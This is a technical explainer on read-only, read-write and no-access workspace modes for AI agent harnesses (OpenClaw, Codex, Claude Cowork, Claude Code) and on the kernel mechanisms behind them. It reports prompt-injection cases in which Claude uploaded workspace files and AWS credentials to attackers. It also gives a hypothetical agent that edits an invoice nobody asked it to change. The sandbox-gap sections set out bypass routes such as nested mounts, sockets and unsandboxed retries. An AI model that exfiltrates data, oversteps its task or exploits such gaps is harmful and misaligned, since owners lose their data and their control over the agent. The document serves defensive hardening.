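# Workspace access modes for AI agents: no access, read-only and read-write

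## What the three access modes are and what they limit

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual AI agent as a language model that takes a task stated in ordinary language and completes it by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser. Agents that run commands and edit files do so in a workspace, the directory that holds the files for the job. Whoever deploys the agent sets its access mode, which determines whether the agent has no access to the workspace, can only read it, or can read and change it.

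Suppose a folder holds two hundred invoices as text files, and the owner asks an agent which supplier charged the most in March. The model cannot open a file by itself. It can only produce text, including requests to use tools. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the question and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to list the folder, and the harness runs the listing and returns the file names. The model then requests some of the files, and the exchange continues until it can answer. If the harness offers a shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, the model may skip most of the reading and write a ten-line script that adds up the totals.

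That script can run directly on the owner's computer, with all the owner's rights, or in a sandbox, an environment with limits on files, processes and network. The agent cannot lift these limits because something outside the agent enforces them. A new sandbox doesn't contain the invoices, so the harness mounts the folder, making it visible at a path inside the sandbox. The mount can be read-only or writable. The agent may also get a scratch directory, a private writable place separate from the workspace, for the script and any notes.

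Answering the invoice question requires read access and perhaps a little scratch space, but not permission to change an invoice. Renaming all the invoices by date would require write access. Converting a price that the owner typed into the chat would require no access to the files.

### The three values in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a harness that people run on their own machines and can connect to chat services such as Slack and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* defines three values for the `workspaceAccess` setting: `none` (no access), `ro` (read-only) and `rw` (read-write).

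The default is `none`. In this mode, the agent's tools work in a private directory that OpenClaw keeps under `~/.openclaw/sandboxes`, and the workspace does not appear anywhere in the sandbox. The private directory is writable, so an agent with "no access" to the workspace can still write a script, run it and read the results. Under `ro`, OpenClaw mounts the workspace read-only at `/agent` and disables the file tools `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. Under `rw`, it mounts the workspace at `/workspace` for reading and writing, and those tools stay available.

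Switching an agent from `none` to `ro` adds read access but also removes file tools the agent had under `none`. For example, an agent switched to `ro` so that it can see the invoices loses the file tools it was using for its own notes.

The `none` mode withholds a directory, but the agent can still receive copies of files from it. OpenClaw copies incoming attachments into the private directory that the agent uses under `none`, so an owner who attaches an invoice to a chat message has given the agent that invoice. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Workspace access* adds that the harness also places read-only copies of "skills" there, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. A coding session can receive a private Git checkout, a copy of one chosen commit of a project, and the agent can write to that copy under both `none` and `rw`.

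The setting also takes effect only when tools run in a sandbox. Sandboxing is optional, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, and when it is off, tools run on the host, the computer running OpenClaw. In that case, `none` provides no protection. If an operator requires sandboxing for a class of users, such as guests, OpenClaw lowers a configured `rw` to `ro` and logs a warning, so that those users do not share one writable workspace.

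### Similar names in other products

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three modes of its own, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists as `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a partly overlapping set of three modes for mounting a folder, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists as read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete.

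| What the agent may do with the workspace | OpenClaw | Codex | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `none` | no such mode; a `deny` rule comes nearest | no such mode; a session with no attached folder comes nearest |
| Read | `ro` | `read-only` | read-only |
| Read and change, but not delete | — | — | read-write-no-delete |
| Read, change and delete | `rw` | `workspace-write` | read-write |
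| Anything, with no sandbox | sandboxing off | `danger-full-access` | — |

The narrowest mode can differ between products, and the most likely mistake is to assume it is the same. Codex's tightest standard mode, `read-only`, still lets it inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands. To hide the invoices from Codex, the owner has to write a rule. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of profiles, still in beta, that gives each path a value of `read`, `write` or `deny`, and `deny` blocks both reading and writing.

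OpenClaw and Codex also differ in how they treat files outside the workspace. OpenClaw's setting determines which files are visible inside the sandbox, while Codex's built-in workspace profile mainly limits where commands can write. To confine reading to the workspace as well, a Codex user has to deny access to the filesystem root and then reopen the few system paths that ordinary tools need. Unlike OpenClaw's `rw`, the Codex profile allows writes to the system's temporary directories and keeps subfolders such as `.git` and `.codex` read-only.

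Cowork has no mode called "none", but an administrator can set up something very close to OpenClaw's `none`. In the version of Claude Desktop for third-party deployments, an empty list of permitted folders leaves the agent with its own scratch space and no way to read or write the user's files, as Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* explains. When Anthropic described Cowork's mount modes, Cowork ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Sessions now run on Anthropic's servers and reach local folders through the desktop app. The user must attach those folders manually, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Claude can read, write and delete files in the attached folders, though Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a prompt that asks the user's permission before any permanent deletion.

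A read-only setting may restrict only some of an agent's tools. When an administrator of Claude Desktop marks a folder "Read only", Claude's file tools cannot change anything in it. But Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* warns that in the app's Code tab, shell commands, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (separate programs that supply an agent with extra tools) can still change the folder. A script run there to total the invoices could overwrite them. Similarly, when OpenClaw's sandbox is a remote machine, the `ro` setting alone does not make paths read-only for shell commands on that machine, so the remote host has to impose the limit itself.

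### Disclosure, alteration and loss

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, passed on a classification that security specialists already found useful. It sorts violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. For files in a workspace these become disclosure, alteration and loss. (Denial of use is really the broader idea. Their examples include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer.)

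"Unauthorized" in this scheme means contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information, and Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Likewise, an agent with legitimate access can still do harm, either by mistake or through prompt injection, in which the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them.

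With `none`, the agent cannot alter, destroy or disclose files in the workspace, leaving aside any copies that someone has placed in the sandbox. With a properly enforced `ro`, it cannot alter or destroy the files through the mount, but it can still disclose them. With `rw`, it can do all three, and the mode at most confines direct damage to one directory.

A case Anthropic reported from Cowork shows that read access is enough to leak data. A malicious file in the user's mounted workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The sandbox allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. A read-only mount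 would not have stopped the attack, because it did not require changing any files. Anthropic's remedy was a network proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

On every run, the files an agent reads go to the company that serves the model, with or without a sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The owner of the invoices may accept this, but if not, even `ro` gives the agent too much access.

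### Least privilege and blast radius

The usual rule for choosing a mode is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder call it least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so their argument applies even without an attacker. For the invoice question, the rule suggests read-only access with some scratch space.

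Their paper also contains the best argument for making `none` the default. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system starts from no access and identifies the conditions that permit it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an agent is wrongly denied the invoices, it cannot answer and the owner finds out within a minute, whereas an agent wrongly given write access still answers the question, and the error may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

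Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's job changes with each user request. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarize the same issue. The first request needs write access to one comment box, and the second needs no write access. Resetting the agent and recalculating its permissions between requests would be secure, but the agent would lose the context it had built up. An access mode applies one of only three settings to a whole directory, so it will often grant more access than the task requires. Some deployments make the choice of mode less restrictive through staging, which means holding an agent's changes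 apart from the real files until someone accepts them.

Blast radius is the most damage a failure could do, given what the agent can reach. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage, and reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with capability and access. An access mode limits the potential damage. An agent with `ro` is presumably just as likely to misread a request or obey an injected one as the same agent with `rw`, but it can do less damage as a result.

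The other common safeguard is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. Prompts depend on that person's attention, and Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of them. A read-only mount blocks writes whether or not anyone is paying attention, which is a good reason to choose the access mode first and treat prompts as an addition.

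The damage an agent can do depends on the directory as much as on the mode. Write access to a home directory puts nearly everything at risk, rather than, for example, a single folder of invoices. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises against using a home directory as a workspace because it can expose OpenClaw's own configuration, among other things. Write access to a small folder can also lead to damage elsewhere later. OpenAI cautions that scripts and build steps written by Codex persist, and that other tools or people may run them outside the sandbox.

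Restricting an agent's access to limit the damage it can do also limits how useful it can be. Anthropic runs code for its chat product, claude.ai, in a temporary container on its own infrastructure, where Claude has no persistent workspace and no access to the user's files. Anthropic describes both the possible damage and the upper limit on what Claude can do there as minimal.

### What the mode does not govern

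Each of these products controls network access separately from file access. OpenClaw's default container has no network in any access mode until someone configures one. OpenAI says Codex's default `workspace-write` mode also keeps the network off until the user enables it. A Codex profile can also combine read-only file access with a list of permitted domains. Exfiltration requires both something to read and a way to send it, so the protection `ro` provides depends on the network setting and is far stronger with no network than with an open one.

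Credentials are often stored outside the workspace, where its access mode does not apply. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt told Claude to read the file `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to a cloud account, and post the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Making the project folder read-only would not have prevented this. Anthropic concluded that the environment must keep such files out of reach and block the outgoing request. When secrets are stored inside the workspace, as they are in the `.env` files of many software projects, every mode that permits reading exposes them unless a narrower rule, such as Codex's `deny`, blocks access to them.

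OpenClaw also lets an operator mount extra host directories in the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* states that these mounts are independent of `workspaceAccess` and writable unless the operator specifies otherwise. An agent set to `none` can therefore have write access to a folder of real files if the operator doesn't make the mount read-only. OpenClaw blocks some mounts, including the home-directory locations where credentials are usually stored.

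Workspace access modes also do not limit tools that act on remote services without touching the workspace. OpenClaw's sample configuration for a public-facing agent sets `workspaceAccess` to `none` and denies it every file and shell tool, but allows it to send messages through Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. Such an agent cannot damage a file, but it can send messages that embarrass its owner to many people. Codex's profiles likewise leave app connectors and browser use to other controls. In Cowork, "computer use" lets Claude click and type on the user's own screen. It can open, change or delete files outside the attached folders, and the prompt that guards against permanent deletion does not cover it.

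A tool policy is the harness's list of the tools that an agent may or may not call. Even a strict policy does not necessarily make the workspace read-only. OpenClaw's policy filters tools by name and does not examine what a shell command does, so an agent without `write` and `edit` can still overwrite an invoice with a one-line command if the workspace is writable and the shell tool is available. For a read-only agent, OpenClaw therefore recommends denying the shell tools as well as the file-writing tools, unless the sandbox's filesystem or another boundary on the host already enforces read-only access.

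## How the operating system enforces the mode

Suppose OpenClaw has mounted the invoice folder read-only at `/agent`, and the agent still has its shell tool, `exec`. While adding up the March totals, the model finds an invoice with no total and decides to fill one in, although the owner never asked for that.

### One refused write

The model outputs text requesting a call to `exec` with the command `echo "Total: 1200.00" >> /agent/0312.txt`. The harness checks its tool policy, finds that the agent may call `exec`, and starts a shell inside the sandbox to run the command. In the shell, `>>` means append to a file, so the shell has to open the invoice for writing. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can access the disk directly, so the shell sends it a request, known as a system call, to open the file. The call includes the file's path and the kind of access the shell needs.

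The kernel follows the path one part at a time, and at `/agent` it enters a read-only mount. It returns the error code `EROFS` instead of the handle the shell needs for writing. The shell prints "Read-only file system", the harness sends that line back to the model as the result of the tool call, and the invoice stays unchanged. *8.2 bind mounts*, by yeasy, shows the same message from a Docker container after an attempt to create a file on a read-only mount.

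The kernel checked the mount, as it would have for any other program in the sandbox, and had no information about the model, the harness or the tool policy. A Python script has to use the same system calls to change a file, as does a spreadsheet library that the script loads or any program that the library starts. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* explains that OpenClaw relies on mounts because the mode then covers shell commands, file tools, child processes and libraries, and its developers don't have to repeat the check in every part of their code. If the harness instead kept its own list of permitted paths, a shell or a library could open files without checking the list.

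The Linux kernel refuses writes to a read-only workspace even when the process runs as the administrator. In the kernel's source code, the check for filesystems that are read-only as a whole carries the comment "Nobody gets write access to a read-only fs", and the read-only flag on a single mount has the same effect. An administrator might be able to change the flag, however, so the sandbox has to withhold that power as well.

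### Mount namespaces and bind mounts

Linux mount namespaces and bind mounts let the owner keep editing the invoices while the agent uses the same files but cannot edit them.

A mount namespace is a separate list of mounts for a group of processes. According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of its creator's list, and by default later changes to either list don't affect the other. Processes in different namespaces can therefore see different directory trees on the same machine. To enforce a mode like `none`, whoever builds the sandbox leaves the invoices folder out of its tree, so programs inside the sandbox have no path to it.

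The Linux manual page *mount* defines a bind mount as one that makes a file or directory subtree visible at another point in the tree. It copies nothing, so if the owner corrects an invoice on the host, the agent immediately sees the correction at `/agent`. The read-only flag applies to the mount, not the files. Kerrisk, then the maintainer of the Linux manual pages, said it makes access through one mount point read-only without affecting other mount points. The owner can still write to the folder through its usual path.

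LWN reported that in kernels up to 2.6.25, a bind mount kept the options of the original mount, so a request for a read-only view of a writable folder produced a writable one without an error message. Those kernels are long out of use, but similar silent failures still occur with nested mounts, as described below, and a test write is an easy precaution.

The kernel can also lock the read-only flag. When a read-only mount passes from a more privileged namespace to a less privileged one, processes in the less privileged one cannot make it writable. In an example from the Linux man-pages, a process inside such a namespace tries to remount a read-only bind mount as writable. The attempt fails with "permission denied", even though the process has the administrator's user ID within that namespace.

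### Docker, bubblewrap, Seatbelt and Landlock

Most harnesses don't make these system calls themselves. Instead, they use a tool that turns a short option or a set of rules into kernel restrictions. These tools differ in when they fix the policy.

Docker runs programs in containers, each with its own view of the filesystem. An operator gives a container access to a host folder with an entry of the form `host-folder:container-folder:ro` for read-only access, or `:rw` for read-write. OpenClaw's configuration uses the same form. Docker's *Bind mounts* warns that the mount is writable if the operator gives no mode. It also says that Docker ignores `:ro` on containers that it runs as managed "services", so the flag in a configuration file doesn't prove that the mount is read-only. Docker sets up mounts when it creates the container, so an OpenClaw operator who changes one has to recreate the sandbox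 for the change to take effect.

Bubblewrap (command `bwrap`) is a smaller Linux tool that needs no administrator rights. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with an empty filesystem, and the launch options add folders to it. `--bind` adds a writable folder, `--ro-bind` adds a read-only one, and any folder not added is absent. By default, bubblewrap also removes the sandboxed process's capabilities, which are the separate permissions that together make up an administrator's power in Linux.

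Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux, along with seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks chosen system calls. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts each command there through `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode. Seatbelt applies rules to files where they are, without building a new directory tree. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and Anthropic notes that their limits extend to every program a command starts, such as `npm` or `terraform`.

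Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict itself. The Linux man page *landlock(7)* describes three system calls. One creates a set of rules, one adds a rule that ties access rights to a directory and everything under it, and one applies the set to the calling thread. Every process that the thread later starts inherits the restrictions. A harness can therefore start a small launcher process that restricts itself and then starts the agent's command. The command can add another layer of rules, but it can't lift the existing restrictions, because the kernel permits an action only if every layer permits it.

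| Mechanism | How it expresses read-only | When the policy is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Docker bind mount | `:ro` or `readonly` on the mount | when Docker creates the container |
| bubblewrap | `--ro-bind` | when the command starts |
| Seatbelt, as Codex uses it | a profile passed to `sandbox-exec` | when the command starts |
| Landlock | rules that grant reading but no form of writing | whenever a process applies them to itself; later rules can only tighten them |

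Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before applying the rules, so the process has to apply the rules before it opens the invoices.

A Landlock policy must also list each right it restricts, and writing to a file and truncating it (cutting it short) are separate rights. A program can truncate a file without the right to write to it, so the Linux man-pages recommend always specifying both. Linux 6.2 introduced the truncation right, so a read-only policy that relies on Landlock alone needs that version or later. Some distributors add newer features to older kernels, so a program should check which version of Landlock the kernel has. Even with the truncation right, Landlock cannot restrict some smaller changes that a read-only mount does block, such as changes to a file's permissions or owner. Landlock rules follow files through bind mounts but not through OverlayFS, the layered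 filesystem used in some forms of staging.

### Commands that run outside the sandbox

None of these mechanisms restricts a command that runs somewhere else, and harnesses have several ways of letting that happen.

If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting turns this into a hard failure, and anyone who relies on the sandbox to keep an agent read-only should switch it on. The sample program in the Landlock manual also continues unrestricted on a kernel without Landlock. For users whose role requires sandboxing, OpenClaw takes the safer course and blocks the command if it cannot set up the sandbox.

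The harness may also run a refused command again with fewer limits. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude Code prompts the model to analyze the failure, and the model may retry with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The user has to approve the retry, which is a weaker safeguard than the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore the parameter, although commands that the configuration already excludes from the sandbox still run outside it. In Codex, an agent set to `read-only` with an approval policy of `never` can only read files and cannot request more access.

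OpenClaw's "elevated" mode runs `exec` outside the sandbox for senders the operator has listed, so a read-only mount inside the sandbox doesn't restrict those commands. Elevated mode doesn't override the tool policy, so an agent that isn't allowed to call `exec` still can't run shell commands this way.

### Why removing the write tools is not enough

The harness checks only the tool's name, and it does this before any shell starts. If the workspace had been writable, removing `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` would therefore not have stopped the command above.

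The University of Vermont's guidance for its staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, describes two paths to the same files. Claude Code's built-in file tools run inside the Claude Code process, where permission rules govern them. Shell commands and the programs they start run as separate processes, where the operating system's sandbox applies. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found the same division, with access checks in individual tools and not in the process as a whole.

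If a sandbox covers only shell commands, the agent's built-in file tools can still change an invoice. In Claude Code, a `denyWrite` entry in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from writing to a folder but does not restrict the `Edit` tool. A permission rule that denies `Edit` on that folder is better, because Claude Code applies it to the file tools and also adds its path to the sandbox configuration. The rule then blocks shell writes too, provided the sandbox is running.

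A read-only agent therefore needs either a read-only mount or no shell. The mount is the better choice wherever the sandbox can enforce it, because the agent can keep the shell and run its ten-line script over the invoices. Where the sandbox cannot enforce it, as on the remote machines where OpenClaw's `ro` setting alone does not restrict shell commands, the safe option is to remove the shell and every other tool that can run code. The agent must then read the invoices through a file tool, one request after another, which is slower and, for two hundred files, probably makes arithmetic errors more likely.

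A tool policy is still necessary with the mount in place, because OpenClaw plugins run inside its main process on the host, where the sandbox's mounts do not restrict them. If a plugin supplies a tool that edits files, only the tool policy or the plugin's own code can prevent the agent from using it to change the invoices.

### OpenClaw's read-only profile

OpenClaw publishes a sample profile that combines the two controls. Adapted to the invoice folder, it looks like this:

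```json5
{
  agents: {
    entries: {
      invoices: {
        default: true,
        workspace: "~/invoices",
        tools: {
          allow: ["read"],
          deny: ["exec", "process", "browser", "write", "edit", "apply_patch"],
        },
        sandbox: { workspaceAccess: "ro", mode: "all", scope: "agent" },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The `mode` value determines whether the rest of the `sandbox` line has any effect. With `"all"`, every session runs in a sandbox. With `"non-main"`, the owner's main session runs on the host, outside the read-only mount, while other sessions, such as group chats, run in the sandbox. The `scope` value gives this agent its own sandbox.

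OpenClaw's tool policy blocks every tool missing from a non-empty `allow` list, so an agent that may call only `read` has no shell access. Entries in the `deny` list override those in the `allow` list, so if `exec` is denied, the agent still won't get a shell if someone later adds `exec` to the allowed tools.

If an operator drops the `allow` list and keeps the sample's denials, the profile is weaker because the sample does not deny `code_execution` by name. Denying all of `group:runtime`, OpenClaw's group of code-running tools, is safer because it covers `exec`, `process` and `code_execution`.

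This profile is stricter than the invoice question requires, since either the mount or the missing shell alone would protect the files from an ordinary command. The profile is intended for agents that take messages from several people (OpenClaw's sample is for a "family" agent), and for them the duplication seems worth the lost speed. An owner working alone could also allow `exec` and rely on the mount. `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the current settings, including whether the current session is sandboxed and its workspace access.

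### Links and path checks

A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. A program that controls access by comparing paths as text can make the wrong decision when a path contains a symbolic link. For example, `/workspace/reports/march.txt` appears to be inside the workspace, but `reports` may link to a folder elsewhere. The program has to resolve the links first and then check the resulting path.

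OpenClaw checks the path of each host folder that an operator mounts, first as written and then after resolving any links, so a link cannot bring in a folder from its blocked list under a harmless name. If the path does not exist yet, OpenClaw resolves the nearest existing parent folder. Codex's workspace mode keeps `.git`, where Git stores a project's history, read-only. In some checkouts, `.git` is a short file that points to the real directory. OpenAI says that Codex follows this pointer and protects the real directory as well.

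The kernel's own check avoids this problem because it resolves links as it follows a path and applies the flag of the mount where the path ends. Inside a sandbox with its own mount namespace, a link to a host folder that isn't mounted there does not resolve.

### Extra and nested mounts

Each extra folder keeps its own mode, whatever the value of `workspaceAccess`. In an example from OpenClaw, a research agent has a writable workspace, a read-only folder of reference material and a writable folder for drafts. Changing the workspace to `ro` would leave the drafts folder writable. Operators can easily lose track of extra folders because OpenClaw merges the entries for all agents with those for one agent.

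Two mounts can also lead to the same files. An example in Docker's documentation mounts one folder twice in the same container, writable at `/app` and read-only at `/app2`. The container can change the files through `/app`, so the read-only mount doesn't protect them. To protect the invoices, no writable extra mount should include the invoice folder or any folder above it. `docker inspect` lists every mount in a container and shows `"RW": false` for the read-only ones.

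Nested mounts are harder to notice. Suppose the invoice folder contains a network drive mounted at the subfolder `archive`. The drive is a separate mount, so a read-only flag on the invoice folder may not apply to it. Kubernetes (2024), the documentation of a widely used system for running containers across many machines, gives an example. A container mounts `/mnt` with `readOnly: true`, and the host has a writable network drive at `/mnt/my-nfs-server`. The container can write to the drive but not to the rest of `/mnt`.

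Linux 5.12 added a system call that can set the read-only flag on a mount and everything beneath it. Kubernetes has used it since version 1.30 through an option named `recursiveReadOnly`, which the operator must set in addition to `readOnly`. Its developers kept the option off by default so that existing setups would not change. Docker applies the flag to nested mounts automatically on Linux 5.12 or later, but leaves them writable on older kernels. With `bind-recursive=readonly` in the mount entry, Docker reports an error on those kernels instead. In bubblewrap, the `--remount-ro` option affects only the mount it names, so nested mounts need their own options.

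### Sockets on a read-only mount

A Unix socket appears as a file in a directory, but instead of storing data, it lets programs exchange messages with a service on the same machine. Docker takes commands this way, usually through `/var/run/docker.sock`.

A read-only mount does not block those messages. The Linux kernel's check for read-only filesystems applies to regular files, directories and symbolic links, but not to sockets. According to the Linux man-pages, a program needs write permission on the socket to connect, which is separate from the mount's read-only flag. In *docker socket*, amf3 could not delete a socket on a read-only mount or change its metadata, but could still connect to it. The service then carries out requests with its own rights, outside the sandbox, where the agent's read-only mount does not apply.

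OpenClaw warns that mounting Docker's socket effectively gives the sandbox control of the host. Datadog's monitoring product checks containers for risky settings and fails any that mount the socket, even read-only, because every Docker command remains available. Datadog recommends removing the mount and, if a tool must manage Docker, giving it a proxy that passes only the requests it needs.

Folders mounted into an agent's workspace should contain files but no service sockets. OpenClaw enforces part of this by refusing extra mounts from `/run` and `/var/run`, where such sockets usually are. A change by Noack (2026), in *landlock*, gave Landlock an access right for connections to sockets that have a path in the filesystem. The Linux kernel's *landlock* documentation lists this right from version 9 of the Landlock interface. Linux 7.0 has version 8, so on that kernel and earlier ones, a Landlock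 policy that makes a folder read-only cannot block connections to a socket inside it.

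## No access: tasks that need none of the project's files

An operator can avoid problems with links, nested mounts and sockets by leaving the workspace out of the sandbox. OpenClaw does this by default, and many tasks can be done without the project's files.

The clearest cases are stateless tasks sent through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A task is stateless if the request contains everything the agent needs, the reply contains the result, and nothing has to be saved afterwards. Examples include translating a paragraph and sorting a complaint into one of three categories.

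The interfaces to language models mostly work this way already. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface to Claude is stateless by default, so a program that continues a conversation has to send the whole conversation again with each request. (With message threads, a beta feature, Anthropic can keep the conversation instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

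### A support ticket, step by step

Anthropic's *Ticket routing* describes a task that needs no tools. A program inserts a customer's message into a prompt with three possible labels: "Support, Feedback, Complaint", "Order Tracking" and "Refund/Exchange". The model writes its reasoning and one label, and the program extracts the label. In one sample ticket, a customer annoyed by pop-ups asks the company to open the account and read out the address on file. The model cannot look up the address, so it can only label the message. If a ticket contains injected instructions, the worst result is a wrong label, provided the program acts only on the label.

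Most support work also involves looking something up. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. Suppose one of the customers, Mei Davis, gives the zip code 80217 and asks whether order #W2890441 has arrived. The harness gives the model two of the shop's lookup tools.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
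| 1. Model | the ticket, the three labels and descriptions of the two tools | a request to call `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the name and zip code |
| 2. Shop's API | that call, which the harness makes | the customer ID `mei_davis_8935` |
| 3. Model | everything from step 1, plus the call and its result | a request to call `get_order_details` with the order number |
| 4. Shop's API | that call | the order record, with the customer ID, items, prices and status |
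| 5. Model | everything so far | the label "Order Tracking" and a reply that the order has arrived |

The harness makes the calls with the shop's API key, which is never exposed to the model, and it can discard the whole exchange once the reply is sent. No step reads or writes a file. The lookup doesn't quite fit the definition, because the order record arrives during the task. The agent keeps no state itself, but other tools in the same set can change the data stored in the shop's database.

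### Files without the workspace

Some tasks involve a few files that the user can hand over. OpenClaw copies an attached invoice into `media/inbound` in the agent's scratch directory, where the agent can run a script over it and write a summary next to it. Changes to the copy don't affect the owner's original. If the owner corrects the invoice later, the agent goes on using the old figures, whereas a bind mount would give it the corrected file.

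When an agent generates an image, a video or a piece of music, OpenClaw also puts a copy in the scratch directory, up to 50 MiB, so that the agent can edit it with shell commands. The chat channel still gets the original.

When the sandbox leaves out the workspace, skills stored there need to be copied in because OpenClaw's `read` tool can open only paths inside the sandbox. Keeping the copies read-only seems right, since an agent that could edit its skills could change how later runs behave.

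To collect the results, the user can browse and download the scratch directory's contents in OpenClaw's Files view. If that directory is unavailable, the view does not fall back to the shared workspace. (A private Git checkout, also available under `none`, returns its changes by another route.)

Developers who use Claude through its API can have it run code in a container on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, each shell command gets a new, empty output directory, and the API returns only the files at the top level of that directory. Anything the agent writes elsewhere stays in the container. A developer who expects a report and receives nothing can reuse the container and ask Claude to copy the file to the top level of the output directory.

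### OpenClaw's public-facing agent

Besides withholding the workspace, OpenClaw's sample profile for an agent that talks to strangers runs every session in a sandbox and names the tools the agent may and may not call. These are the main ones:

| Tools | Setting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | deny | no file tools, even for the scratch directory |
| `exec`, `process` | deny | no shell |
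| `browser` | deny | no web browsing |
| `cron` | deny | no scheduled jobs that keep running after the chat |
| `gateway` | deny | no view of OpenClaw's configuration, which can expose secrets |
| `discord`, `slack`, `telegram`, `whatsapp` | allow | messages through four chat services |
| `sessions_list`, `sessions_history`, `sessions_send`, `sessions_spawn`, `session_status` | allow | access to other sessions, within the limits below |

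The scratch directory still exists, but the agent has no file or shell tool to open it. The agent works almost entirely from message text.

The session tools need the most care. A session is one conversation with its transcript, and by default these tools cover every session on the installation, including those of other agents and users. The sandbox limits the public agent to its own session and any it starts. But in OpenClaw's samples the owner's personal assistant runs without a sandbox, so it could read the public agent's transcripts. Instructions that a stranger injected into those transcripts could therefore reach an agent with full access to the owner's files.

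To prevent this, the sample sets session visibility to `tree`, so most sessions can see only themselves and the sessions they start. An agent's main session can still see all of that agent's sessions unless visibility is set to the stricter value, `self`. Either value applies to the whole installation.

The sample allows `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`, although OpenClaw recommends on the same page that both be denied to any agent that handles untrusted content. An operator whose public agent doesn't delegate work should deny them.

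The messaging tools could also be narrower. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* includes a family chat group profile that lets the agent send messages only to the current conversation. The same restriction would prevent a stranger from getting a public agent to message somebody else.

### Code execution in claude.ai

Unlike OpenClaw's public agent, Claude's chat product runs code. It once produced only text and in-app documents, but since September 2025 it has also produced spreadsheets, slide decks and PDFs, as Anthropic announced in *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025). For example, if a user uploads a CSV file of invoices and asks for a quarterly report, Claude writes a Python script, runs it in a container and offers the finished document for download. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* sets a limit of 30 MB per file for both uploads and downloads.

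Each session's temporary container runs under gVisor, a layer that handles most of a program's system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel. Users never share a container. Because the container doesn't hold the user's own files, the isolation mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and protects customers from one another. Anthropic reports that most of the preparation for launch was conventional security work, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

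Anthropic rates the possible damage as minimal, which seems fair for the container alone, though a connector to another service can increase it considerably. Anthropic seems to underestimate the container's usefulness, which it rates equally low. Claude can use the container to build a financial model with working formulas or train a machine-learning model on uploaded data, and many office tasks require no more than that. The container is of limited use for work on a large existing project.

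Organizations on the Enterprise plan can turn network access off, limit it to package managers (services for installing software), also allow chosen domains, or allow nearly the whole internet. On individual plans, access to approved package sources is on by default. Turning network access off stops code in the container from sending data out directly, but MCP connectors can still communicate with outside services.

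### What the agent has to do without

The largest drawback of no access is that the agent lacks project context. An agent given only one invoice cannot notice that the supplier charged a different rate in the other 199 invoices, and an agent given only one source file cannot see which other files depend on it. Anthropic gives Claude Code access to the filesystem, shell and network because it judges that coding agents are of limited use without them.

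The agent also forgets what it was told in earlier sessions. If the owner explains on Monday that two supplier names refer to the same company, a new session on Tuesday won't have that fact unless someone supplies it again. But forgetting has a security benefit. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in persistent memory, a mounted workspace or a saved state directory comes back each time the agent starts. If the container is deleted when the session ends, any injected files are deleted with it.

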